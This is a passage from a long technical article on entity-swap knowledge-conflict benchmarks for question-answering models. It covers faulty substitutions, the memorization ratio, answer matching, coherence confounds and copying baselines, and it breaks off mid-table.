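The substituted name can also belong to someone the model has learned about. One DisentQA passage replaces the original answer, James Stewart, with Michael Crawford, and so describes Crawford as an Australian actor, born on 21 October 1975, who plays Justin in the soap opera *Home and Away*. Michael Crawford is also the name of a well-known English actor, born in 1942, who was the first to play the title role in *The Phantom of the Opera*. A model that has learned about both men therefore has two reasons to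 doubt the passage, although the tester intended only the conflict with facts about Stewart.

### Replacements in the wrong place

The program can also replace too much. One of Longpre and colleagues' questions is what lies east of the Jordan River, and the original answer is the country of Jordan. The edited passage begins "The His Airness River is a 251-kilometre long river". "His Airness" is a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan, so the program apparently linked the country to the wrong Wikidata entry. It then replaced "Jordan" inside the name of the river, which the question still calls the Jordan. T5 answered "al-qurnah", a town in Iraq, but it's not obvious what a careful reader would have answered.

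Short aliases are especially risky. ConFiQA's passage about the film *Gully Boy* reads "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai" instead of "Set in the streets of Mumbai". The program probably treated the word "in" as a mention of India, whose country code is "IN". In a passage about Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the program replaced only the first word of "Microsoft Corporation" and produced "United Nations Corporation".

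Sometimes the substitute has the right label but doesn't fit the sentence. An earlier example was "1000 sq metres farmers", where one quantity replaced another regardless of the units. ConFiQA describes an Indian prime minister as "born into a Candomblé's family", because the program put the name of a religion where the sentence needed an adjective. Another passage calls Charles Perrault, who wrote *Cinderella*, one of the most influential figures in "international crime", where "crime" was presumably meant as the genre of fiction.

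An item can also have a second right answer. In one of Longpre and colleagues' passages, the swap has Abby graduate from Canberra, but she still earned her master's degree from Georgia State. The question asks where she went to college. T5 answered "Georgia State University", which the test counted as an "other" answer. The original passage had the same ambiguity, with Louisiana State in place of Canberra, but the swap may have made it worse because Georgia State is now the only university in the sentence.

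Most of these mistakes lead to "other" answers, not original ones. These answers lower the rate of substitute answers but aren't counted in the memorization ratio. Broken passages can therefore make a model look bad on the first measure and have little effect on the second.

### Checking the items

The easiest check is to have a program confirm that the substitute is in the passage and the old answer is not. This would catch a full name left unreplaced. It would miss "United Nations Corporation" and the sentence about the streets of Mumbai, and it would also miss the error in the *Raiders* passage if it searched only for "John Williams". Searching for every word of the old answer, as *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* does, would catch the *Raiders* error. But a word search can't detect indirect clues, such as a studio in Santa Monica that points to the United States.

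In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), one of the researchers read 200 swapped items and sorted them into three tiers. Half the items came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one document. A fluent passage reads naturally and contains no hint of the old answer. A borderline passage is slightly awkward or contains a leftover from the old answer, such as a pronoun or surname. A broken passage is incoherent, or its substitute doesn't fit the meaning of the sentence. Only one person graded each item, so it isn't known how often a second reader would have agreed.

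The borderline tier combines two faults that affect a score differently. Awkward wording may make a model rely less on the passage or misread it, without favouring any particular answer. A leftover surname favours the original answer, which the test treats as proof of reliance on memory. A tester who drops only the broken items will keep the passages with leftover surnames. It would be better to grade these passages separately and remove them all, even those that read well.

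### Questions that have no name to swap

Before anyone can check the items, the first step removes questions whose answers are not named entities, which include most questions that ask why something happened or whether a rule applies. Longpre and colleagues say that their method works best on datasets whose answers are entities that a program can easily classify. ConFiQA has a similar limit, since every answer must be the object of one of its 41 relations. The GPT-4o method in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* covers more types of question because it writes a new text for each answer, and about 5,000 of its items are true-or-false questions.

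This exclusion limits what the score covers, though it doesn't damage any single item. A swap could test whether the shop's chatbot gives the new refund period, since 14 days is a quantity, but not whether it follows a new rule that customers may return shoes only if they haven't worn them outside. To test that, a person or a model would have to rewrite the rule.

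## Scoring the answers

In an entity-swap test, a model can give the original answer ("Germany"), the substitute ("Taiwan") or an "other" answer, such as a wrong country or a refusal. Testers count each type and often reduce the three counts to a single number, which depends on which items they keep and how they match answers.

### The memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues introduced the usual summary figure:

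memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

The ratio is 0 for a model that never gives the original answer and 1 for a model that never gives the substitute. It ignores "other" answers completely. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 items:

| | Original | Substitute | Other | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 450 | 500 | 50/500 = 0.10 |
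| Model B | 100 | 900 | 0 | 100/1,000 = 0.10 |

Both models have a ratio of 0.10, but Model A follows the passage half as often as Model B. The rate of original answers alone is no better a summary. It is 5% for Model A and 10% for Model B, which makes Model A look less reliant on memory, but its rate may be lower only because it failed on half the items.

Real results can look like Model A's. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* gave three small models a swapped passage mixed in with four passages that didn't contain the answer, and told them to abstain if the context was insufficient. The models answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% were the planted answer, 3% were the original answer, and 34% were something else. The ratio is therefore below 0.05, which would suggest near-perfect faithfulness, but the models gave the planted answer on only about 26%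 of all items. Most of the rest were abstentions. That benchmark counts abstentions as correct because the planted answer is false, whereas a test with the passage-only norm would count them as failures.

### The 2021 results

Longpre and colleagues tested readers, the components of question-answering systems that produce an answer after a search has found a passage. Their T5 readers gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases after training on Natural Questions and up to 75% after training on news questions.

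Much of this was memory of the training questions. For the Natural Questions reader, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. The ratio also rose with model size. On questions with familiar answers, it rose from under 15% for the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion.

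Among newer models, larger ones still tend to give the remembered answer more often, but the pattern is less consistent. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The rank correlation between a model's size and its rate of remembered answers was 0.53 across six kinds of fact, but only 0.14 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on capital cities.

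Part of the correlation exists because larger models recall more facts. With no false sentence in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book, so they had no remembered author to give when the prompt contained a false one. The same may be true of the smaller T5 readers.

### What the "other" answers contained

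To find out what the third category consisted of, Longpre and colleagues read 40 "other" answers for each kind of swap:

| The "other" answer was | Same-type swap | Alias swap | Type swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variant of the original answer | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| A variant of the substitute | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Another correct answer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| An unrelated piece of the passage | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Invented | 19 | 6 | 26 |
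| Something else | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The first two rows are artefacts of exact string matching. For example, one reader answered "the astros" where the original answer was "the Houston Astros", and the program treated this as a different answer. Such artefacts account for 8 of the 40 answers for same-type swaps, 16 for alias swaps and 4 for type swaps. For the reader that can only select a stretch of the passage, they account for 14 of 40. With samples this small, 8 out of 40 is compatible with a true share of about 10% to 35%.

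These artefacts have a fairly small effect on the ratio. Suppose a reader gives 20% original, 50% substitute and 30% "other" answers, and the "other" answers divide up as in the same-type column. Correct matching would raise the original share to about 22% and the substitute share to about 54%, but the ratio would only rise from 0.286 to 0.293.

The invented answers are harder to interpret. In one swapped passage, "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the reader answered "the oiled bird". The bird can't have come from "Chile", so the reader probably drew on some Spanish learned in training. The memorization ratio excludes this answer, although it looks like reliance on memory.

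### Which items to keep

Longpre and colleagues kept only the items that a model answers correctly with the unedited passage. This removes questions the model couldn't have answered anyway, which lowers the share of "other" answers. But it leaves in questions whose answers the model doesn't remember. The model will rarely give the original answer to these after the swap, so including many of them lowers the ratio.

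Lai and Huang asked models each question without a passage to find out which answers they already knew. When then given a passage and told to give the answer they believed correct, GPT-5.1 adopted the passage's false answer on 33.1% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided and on 76.4% of the rest. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 63.2% and 91.6%. DeepSeek-V3 also knew far fewer of the answers, which raised its overall rate further. Its rate was 37 points higher than GPT-5.1's over all the questions, but 30 points higher when each model was scored only on the questions it knew. Scoring all the questions therefore makes the less knowledgeable model look more faithful to the passage. *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had warned of this unfairness.

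Filtering questions separately for each model leaves each with a different set. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept only the questions that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which cut 142 questions to 86. This makes the models easier to compare, but the remaining questions are about the best-known facts, so the rate of original answers is probably higher than it would be on ordinary questions.

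A single correct answer is also weak evidence that a model holds a firm belief. Llama 2-7B named Mark Lowry as the singer of "Mary Did You Know" for three wordings of the question and Brandy Clark for a fourth. Li, Zhou and colleagues asked each question in seven wordings, grouped the answers that agreed, and calculated the strength of the memory as

S = Σ (Nᵢ/7) log(Nᵢ/7)

where Nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. S is 0 when all seven answers agree and about −0.41 when one differs. In all six models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, the remembered answer became more common as S increased. A test made up of weakly remembered facts will therefore understate how often a model falls back on memory when it is sure of the answer.

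A model's memory can also be wrong. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT saying that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, when the producer was Otto Preminger. If the answer key lists only Preminger as the original answer, and a model ignores the swapped passage and says "Ransohoff", its answer is scored as "other" and the ratio does not count it as reliance on memory.

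Xie and colleagues avoided this by building each conflict around the model's own answer, whether or not it was true. They then showed the model a passage supporting that answer and dropped the question if the model changed its answer anyway. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, the share of questions dropped for this reason ranged from 2.3% for Llama 2-70B to 16.6% for Vicuna-33B.

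### Matching answers to the key

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that string matching often rejects answers that people accept, but rarely accepts answers that they reject. String matching can fail to match "September 8, 2010" to "8 September 2010", for instance. In an entity-swap test, exact matching can therefore misclassify original and substitute answers as "other". This changes the ratio only if a larger share of one kind is misclassified, as might happen when a long name replaces a short one. Exact matching also makes the filter discard items that the model answered correctly in different words.

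Modern chatbots often reply in full sentences, so some testers check only whether the reply contains the right answer. *FaithfulRAG* (2025), which still reports the memorization ratio, measures accuracy this way. This check instead overstates faithfulness, because it passes replies that mention the substitute but reject it, such as "The passage says Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany."

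A model can instead grade the reply by comparing its meaning with the answer key. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this on maths problems, where a rule-based checker can establish which answers are right. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the checker (Scott's pi, maximum 1) was 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness for itself. An entity-swap test always has reference answers, so the grader never needs to decide what is true. Supplying them should reduce model judges' bias towards real-world truth, which would otherwise lead them to mark some substitute answers wrong.

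Even with a key, graders disagree most about the "other" category. Lai and Huang used Gemini 3 Flash as their main grader and had GPT-5.1 regrade 50 responses from each of four categories, with abstentions counted separately from other errors. GPT-5.1 agreed on all 50 true answers, 49 abstentions and 45 planted answers, but on only 40 "other" errors. It reclassified seven of the remaining ten as the true answer and three as the planted one.

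No person checked either grader. The two agreed on 99.4% of a later set of 6,314 responses, but about 95% of those responses were planted answers, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often they agree on the harder category.

### Multiple choice or free answers

Xie and colleagues switched to multiple choice because a free reply can contain both answers. Their models chose between the remembered answer, the conflicting answer and "Uncertain". This removes most matching problems but changes the task. A model that would have answered "the oiled bird" must pick one of the listed options, so the "other" category shrinks. Listing the original answer may prompt a model to produce a fact it wouldn't have recalled, and listing the substitute may help a model that couldn't find it in a garbled passage. Multiple choice could therefore bias the ratio in either direction.

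Including an "Uncertain" option can also change the scores. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers to some reading questions and found that eleven models still answered them at rates from 17% to 100%. Adding a printed "none" option lowered every model's rate, to between 10% and 56%, but ten of the models also declined more of the answerable questions. In an entity-swap test, such an option would probably move both original and substitute answers into "other".

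Some testers compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two answers instead of scoring its reply. Fouilhé and colleagues scored their models both ways. Between the two methods, the rates of remembered answers correlated at about 0.98, but the rates of answers from the context correlated at only 0.73, mainly because the models sometimes wrote a third answer, which the two-way comparison can't record. The two-way comparison probably counts many "other" answers as substitutes.

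The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0.0% of the time when the prompt ended in the question-and-answer form above but 95.0% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country.

### What to report

At a minimum, a tester should report the share of answers in each of the three categories, the same model's score on the unedited passages, and confidence intervals. Separating refusals from other wrong answers also helps.

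A model's score on unedited passages shows whether a low rate of substitute answers is due to the swap. In Lai and Huang's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted the false answer 71.6% of the time on events after its training cutoff, the lowest rate of six models. It also gave the right answer from true passages only 71.6% of the time, so it seems to have been cautious about passages in general rather than resistant to false ones. The score on unedited passages is harder to interpret for facts the model already knows, because the model may be answering from memory.

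For a share p of n independent items, the usual 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Model A's ratio of 10% comes from only 500 answers, so its margin is 2.6 points, compared with 1.9 for Model B. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of formula for fewer than a few hundred items because it tends to give misleading intervals at that size.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but swapped items often aren't. The Natural Questions test set that Li, Zhou and colleagues took from the 2021 study has 4,685 items but only 1,667 different questions. If a model always handled all the items for a question the same way, the correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as the one the formula gives. A tester can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their items, much as Kochelka and colleagues kept together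 all the sentences generated from the same facts.

When two prompts or models are tested on the same items, the interval should be calculated from the differences on each item. Lai and Huang did this for 1,802 questions about recent events, comparing their original prompt with the one that told models to check the passage. The rate of false answers rose by 13.7 points for o4-mini, with an interval of 12.4 to 14.9. For GPT-5.1 it fell by 0.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 1.5 to a rise of 0.1, so the data don't show that the prompt made a difference.

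## Checking whether incoherent text drives the result

A model that gives the original answer after a swap may have ignored the passage, or it may have relied on details in the passage, most of which still pointed to that answer. Counting original answers doesn't separate these cases. In 2023, Xie and colleagues gave the same models swapped passages and passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch to support a conflicting answer. The models tended to keep their remembered answers with the swapped passages and abandon them with the ChatGPT ones. The researchers attributed this reversal to coherence, but the two kinds of passage also differed in other ways.

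### Stubborn with one text, receptive with the other

Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B. They started with 14,267 questions from PopQA and prepared the items for each model separately:

1. They asked the question without a passage and had the model give an answer, followed by a paragraph of supporting background. They dropped the question if the model declined to answer.
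2. They chose a conflicting answer and asked ChatGPT to write a short, realistic passage supporting it, with invented evidence if necessary.
3. They used a separate language model to check that the background and the new passage each supported the intended answer. It was right on 99% of 200 examples that the researchers labelled by hand.
4. They gave the model its own background as a passage and dropped the question if its answer changed.

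These steps left just under 8,000 questions for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B.

Xie and colleagues made the swapped passages by replacing exact mentions of the true answer in the model's own background paragraph with a random entity of the same type. One result was "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." When asked for the capital of the United States, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The models generally kept to their original answers in this way, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't answer "London" because the monument and the country are so closely associated with Washington.

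With the written passages, the same models readily adopted the conflicting answer. Memory still had some influence, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept the remembered answer more often on questions about popular subjects.

The prompt told the models to choose an answer "according to the given information and your knowledge", so a model that answers "Washington D.C." is still following it. The wording was the same for both kinds of passage, so it can't explain the reversal. But this wording makes the experiment a test of which texts persuade a model. A prompt that required answers from the passage alone might produce a smaller gap.

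### What else changed with the text

One of the written passages supports the claim that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. It names Néma three times, cites an official government website and ends with the assurance that "there is no doubt" about it. The London sentence names London once and mentions its status in passing. The written passage is more coherent, but it is also longer, more repetitive and far more emphatic.

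Some swapped text is coherent. The background paragraph about Paris attributes its status to its central location and its long history as a royal centre. With "Néma" in place of "Paris", it would still read smoothly and would name Néma twice. Comparing smooth swaps like this one with clumsy ones would test coherence better than comparing swapped passages with written ones.

The check in the third step probably widened the difference in explicitness. It removed 11% of ChatGPT's remaining items and 50% of Vicuna-33B's because the written passage didn't clearly support the conflicting answer. This left the passages that supported that answer most plainly.

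A more serious problem is that many of the written passages gave the correct answer. When a model's remembered answer was wrong, the researchers used the correct answer from PopQA as the conflicting one. ChatGPT had answered 44.4% of the questions wrongly and 44.6% correctly, so before the later filters about half of its conflicts would have paired a wrong remembered answer with a correct passage. The swap, as Xie and colleagues describe it, started with a background paragraph containing the true answer and replaced that answer. The models may therefore have seemed more likely to accept written passages partly because those passages were more often correct.

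Another of their experiments shows that a clear, consistent statement isn't always enough to make a model follow it. The researchers gave ChatGPT evidence for both answers but cut one side down to the answer alone, such as "Néma is the capital of Kingdom of France."

| Evidence for remembered answer | Evidence for conflicting answer | Chose remembered (%) | Chose conflicting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
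| Full passage | Full passage | 42.7 | 56.7 |
| Answer only | Full passage | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| Full passage | Answer only | 79.9 | 18.8 |

The bare answer is grammatical, explicit and free of internal contradictions, yet it received only about a third as much support as the full passage. Length or detail must therefore matter too, at least when a rival passage is present. Without a rival, one sentence may be enough for a newer model, since GPT-5.5 nearly always followed Jeripity Venkata's single false sentences.

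The cases where written passages failed to change the models' answers give Xie and colleagues' explanation some support. They read 50 of these cases and attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, conflicts with common sense or questions that gave away the answer. They print one example of each, and all three passages contain support for the old answer. A passage arguing that *The Fly* is a romance mentions its elements of science fiction and horror. Another, arguing that snow is black, also says that its crystals give it "a white appearance". The third says that EuroBasket 1953 included cycling but also calls it a significant event in the history of basketball. These passages have the same fault as the London sentence, even though they contain no swapped names. To show that this fault made the models keep their old answers, someone would also have to count how often it occurs in passages that the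 models accepted.

### Crude swaps that caused little memorization

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that crude swaps do not produce many original answers in every model, which suggests that incoherent text alone is not enough to send a model back to its memory. The paper's main model was Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that can combine up to 100 retrieved passages. The researchers replaced the answer in every passage with a random entity of the same type, a method as crude as that of Longpre and colleagues. They kept only questions the reader had answered correctly before the swap.

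| Questions | Passages in training / in test | Original (%) | Substitute (%) | Other (%) | Memorization ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 / 1 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| Natural Questions | 100 / 1 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 27.6 | 1.5 |
| Natural Questions | 100 / 100 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |
| TriviaQA | 1 / 1 | 20.6 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 34.8 |
| TriviaQA | 100 / 1 | 8.6 | 56.2 | 35.2 | 13.3 |
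| TriviaQA | 100 / 100 | 4.9 | 52.6 | 42.5 | 8.5 |

The paper reports memorization below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for readers trained on multiple passages, but its tables show that these figures are for 100 passages in both training and testing. With other numbers of passages, the ratio reached 4.8% and 16.9%. Memorization was still far less common than in the readers trained on one passage.

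The reader trained on 100 passages also had a low ratio when it received only one, so repetition at test time doesn't explain the difference. What the reader learned about passages in training is a better explanation. For Natural Questions, a single retrieved passage contained the answer 48.5% of the time, while a set of 100 contained it 88.7% of the time. A reader that often has to answer when the passage doesn't contain the answer learns to use its memory. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on lower-ranked search results, they likewise found that the less often the training passages contained the answer, the more often the reader gave the original answer after a swap.

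So incoherence alone doesn't produce original answers. It could still have caused many of the "other" answers, which made up about a third of the results on Natural Questions even for the reader trained and tested on 100 passages. A low memorization ratio therefore doesn't mean the edited text was easy to use.

These readers may also have been insensitive to incoherence. Only 3.4% of the 100-passage reader's answers on Natural Questions were absent from the retrieved passages. The researchers also made edits that left the question without an answer, such as changing a sentence to say that the Buffalo Bills "did not win" their division in 1995. The readers still tended to return the old answer with high confidence. If adding a "not" rarely changes a reader's answer, putting a monument in the wrong city is unlikely to change it either. ChatGPT may have been more sensitive to such clashes, in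 which case the two studies don't really conflict.

In both papers, models given passages supporting each answer leaned towards the one they had memorised. A carelessly swapped passage is also mixed evidence, since one name supports the substitute and several details support the original. This would explain the London result without assuming that ChatGPT judged the passage unreliable.

### Implausible answers in readable text

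A passage can be fluent and consistent but still assert something hard to believe. This problem is separate from incoherence, and rewriting the passage won't remove it.

The type swaps of Longpre and colleagues combine the two problems. When they replaced a date or number with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time if the question or its answer was in its training set. T5 was more likely to accept the replacement when the original answer was a person, place or organisation. On questions whose answers were not in the training set, it rarely gave the original answer, whatever the type of swap. The incoherent text therefore seems to have mattered mainly when T5 had memorized an answer.

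But a type swap also produces a substitute that can't answer the question. If the question is when the Bills last won their division, and the program replaces 1995 with St. Ives, a model can reject St. Ives because it isn't a date. The 83% is therefore weak evidence that T5 detected anything wrong with the passage.

The popularity swaps avoid this problem because replacing people with other people almost always produces grammatical text. Longpre and colleagues sorted the people in Wikidata into five equal groups by their Wikipedia page views and made one version of each item from each group. As the substitute became more obscure, T5 gave it less often and gave the original answer or an "other" answer more often. Grammar can't account for this, and plausibility may not either, since John Wayne is no more plausible than an obscure actor as the guard of heaven's gates. Familiar names may just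 have been easier for T5 to produce.

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou varied plausibility more directly. They took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, and altered the answer in each document by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They made slight, significant and comical changes to names, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface respectively.

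The models adopted the altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. A dose of 300 mg fits into a sentence as well as one of 36 mg, so poor grammar can't explain the trend for numbers. Contradictions within the document might explain some of it. If a page recommends starting at 5 mg, reducing the maximum dose from 30 mg to 3 mg makes the page inconsistent, while raising it to 36 mg doesn't. The comical names raise a different problem because they look like jokes.

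The first three columns below cover questions where the model was right without the document and the document was wrong. The last column covers questions where the model was wrong and the document was right.

| Model | Kept its right answer (%) | Adopted the false answer (%) | Neither (%) | Accepted a true correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
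| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

On an entity-swap test, Claude Opus would look by far the least faithful of these models, with a memorization ratio of about 65% against 35% for GPT-4o. Yet it accepted true corrections as often as GPT-4o did. Its low faithfulness score therefore reflects selective resistance, which is the evidence needed to defend such a score as good sense. Part of the selectivity probably comes from confidence, because a model is usually less sure of its wrong answers. Wu and colleagues found that models were less likely to follow the document when they assigned their own answer a higher probability. In the subject with the strongest effect, a ten-percentage-point increase in that probability was associated with a 4.5-point drop in how often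 the models followed the document.

These rates are for models from 2024 and earlier, so they are out of date, but the pattern still matters for choosing substitutes. Two testers could use the same questions and model and get different scores because one picked substitutes close to the original answer and the other picked absurd ones.

### Models of 2026

GPT-5.2 had trouble with implausible passages in Sun and colleagues' study, which suggests that plausibility still affects newer models. But those passages came from different sources and varied in style, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of coherence either.

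Tighidet and colleagues came closer by controlling the consistency of the text. They replaced every entity in some versions of a document and randomly chosen proportions of the entities in others, leaving the rest factual and applying the same consistency rules throughout. As the proportion rose, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first fell, then beyond 50% partly recovered towards its level on fully fictional documents. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict between the models' prior knowledge and the claims in the partly altered text about entities they still recognise.

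An ordinary entity swap changes one entity and leaves the familiar ones around it, so it falls in this mixed range. The result suggests that a swap can make a passage harder to use even when the text is internally consistent. But it concerns accuracy on reasoning questions and doesn't show how many of the extra errors were original answers.

### Varying only coherence

To find out how much incoherence contributes to a score, a tester needs passages that assert the same false fact equally often and equally firmly, and that differ only in how well the other details fit. The London sentence is a convenient start, but "Washington Monument" has two faults. It describes the wrong city, and it contains a word from the old answer. Three versions separate them:

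| Version | Passage |
|---|---|
| Leftover name | London, the capital of the United States, has the Washington Monument. |
| Clashing detail | London, the capital of the United States, has the Lincoln Memorial. |
| Neutral detail | London, the capital of the United States, has a large war memorial. |

Each version names London once, in the same position and with the same claim. The procedure is then as follows:

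1. Choose questions that the model answers consistently without a passage. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest a useful extra check, which is to make sure that the substitute isn't among the answers the model gave to any wording of the question.
2. Write the three versions of each passage. For longer passages, keep the length, the number of mentions and the sentence stating the false fact the same.
3. Make a second copy of each version and add an emphatic sentence, such as "There is no doubt that London is the capital." Add a sentence of similar length on another subject to the first copy, so that only the second gains emphasis and an extra mention.
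4. Put the true answer back into each version and test the model on those too. If accuracy falls with the neutral detail, the rewriting has damaged the passage in some other way.
5. Run every version with the same instruction to answer only from the passage, and count original, substitute and "other" answers separately.

The tester should also measure how surprising each passage is to the model. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. In base 2, a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. For a passage of n tokens, the average is

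mean surprisal = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the i-th token. The tester should calculate this on the passage alone, before adding the question. If a company doesn't reveal these probabilities for its model, an open model can provide a rough substitute.

Average surprisal can mislead because one absurd name adds little to the mean of a long passage. A name also usually becomes more predictable each time it recurs, so a repetitive passage can have a low average whether or not it makes sense. It is better to compare versions of the same item and to look separately at the tokens after the false claim. After the swap, "Lincoln Memorial" should be more surprising than "large war memorial" by a wider margin than when the sentence begins with Washington, D.C. If it isn't, the edit probably hasn't created the clash that the tester intended.

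Suppose the model gives the original answer on 30% of items with the leftover name, 22% with the clashing detail and 12% with the neutral one. The leftover name accounts for 8 points and the clash for another 10. The remaining 12% can't come from details that support the old answer, because the passage no longer has any. If adding the emphatic sentence reduces that figure to 3%, most of the remainder depended on how forcefully the passage stated the fact, and the reversal that Xie and colleagues observed may be due as much to emphasis as to coherence. If instead the neutral detail mainly turns "other" answers into substitutes and leaves the original answers unchanged, the clashing detail was making the passage harder to read without making the model answer from memory.

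## Checking whether copying is enough to pass

A model can also pass an entity-swap test by copying a conspicuous name such as "Taiwan" without working out who fought whom. The usual check is a partial-input baseline, which is the score of a model or rule that sees only part of each item. If a program that ignores most of the question passes, a high score is weak evidence that a model has read the context.

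### Earlier tests that needed little reading

The best-known cases date from 2017 and 2018. The models were far weaker than today's, but the faults lay largely in the tests.

One such test was natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. For a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read a premise taken from a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label. It could do this because the workers tended to use different words for each kind of hypothesis. For example, they often wrote "nobody" or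 "sleeping" in false hypotheses, since a sleeping person can't be doing almost any of the activities that photo captions describe.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried a similar classifier on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. It clearly beat the most common label on six of them and did no better on the other four, so each dataset needs its own check. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found clues to the label in hypotheses written by language models too, so conflict tests whose false passages come from ChatGPT or GPT-4o may have the same problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the words that give away a false hypothesis.

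Reading tests have a similar weakness. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on passages paired with random questions, and on real questions paired with gibberish that contained the candidate answers. One dataset, Who-did-What, asks for the name missing from a news sentence and supplies another article about the same events. A model scored 67.0% on the intact items, 52.2% with random questions and 41.8% with gibberish passages, even though the dataset already excluded questions that a program could solve by picking the first or most frequent name. A well-made reading test can pass this check, however. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 79.1 to 14.8 with random questions and 4.0 with gibberish passages.

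In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to each SQuAD passage and left the questions unchanged. One question is about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, identified in the passage as John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", one system answered "Jeff Dean". When they chose, from up to five such sentences, the one that lowered a model's score most, the average F1 score of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With one sentence chosen at random, the models averaged about 47, while people scored 89.2, down from 92.6. The models were matching words from the question, whether or not the sentence answered it.

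### A copying rule, run by hand

In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) described a rule that neural QA systems seemed to follow: pick an answer of the expected type that is close to words from the question. When they examined their own system's answers, the rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 mistakes.

A version for entity swaps has four steps:

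1. Take the sentence in the passage that shares the most words with the question, ignoring common words such as "the".
2. Work out what type of answer the question needs. "How many" needs a number, "where" a place or institution, and "who" a person, organisation or country. If the question doesn't make this clear, allow any name.
3. List the names of that type in the sentence, and cross out those that the question mentions.
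4. Return the name that remains, or the first one if there are several.

The question in the Taiwan item is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" In the sentence, the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917, over two years after World War I started. The sentence shares the words "world" and "war" with the question. Two names in it fit "Who": the United States and Taiwan. The rule excludes the United States because the question mentions it, so it returns "Taiwan" and passes.

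The rule doesn't use the words "declared war on", so it would also return "Taiwan" if the sentence said that the United States had signed a treaty with Taiwan. It must, however, match "US" to "United States", because otherwise it would return "United States" and fail.

Longpre and colleagues print six more short items to illustrate the "other" answers that their trained readers gave. The rule passes five of them:

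| Question | Names left after step 3 | Rule's result | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
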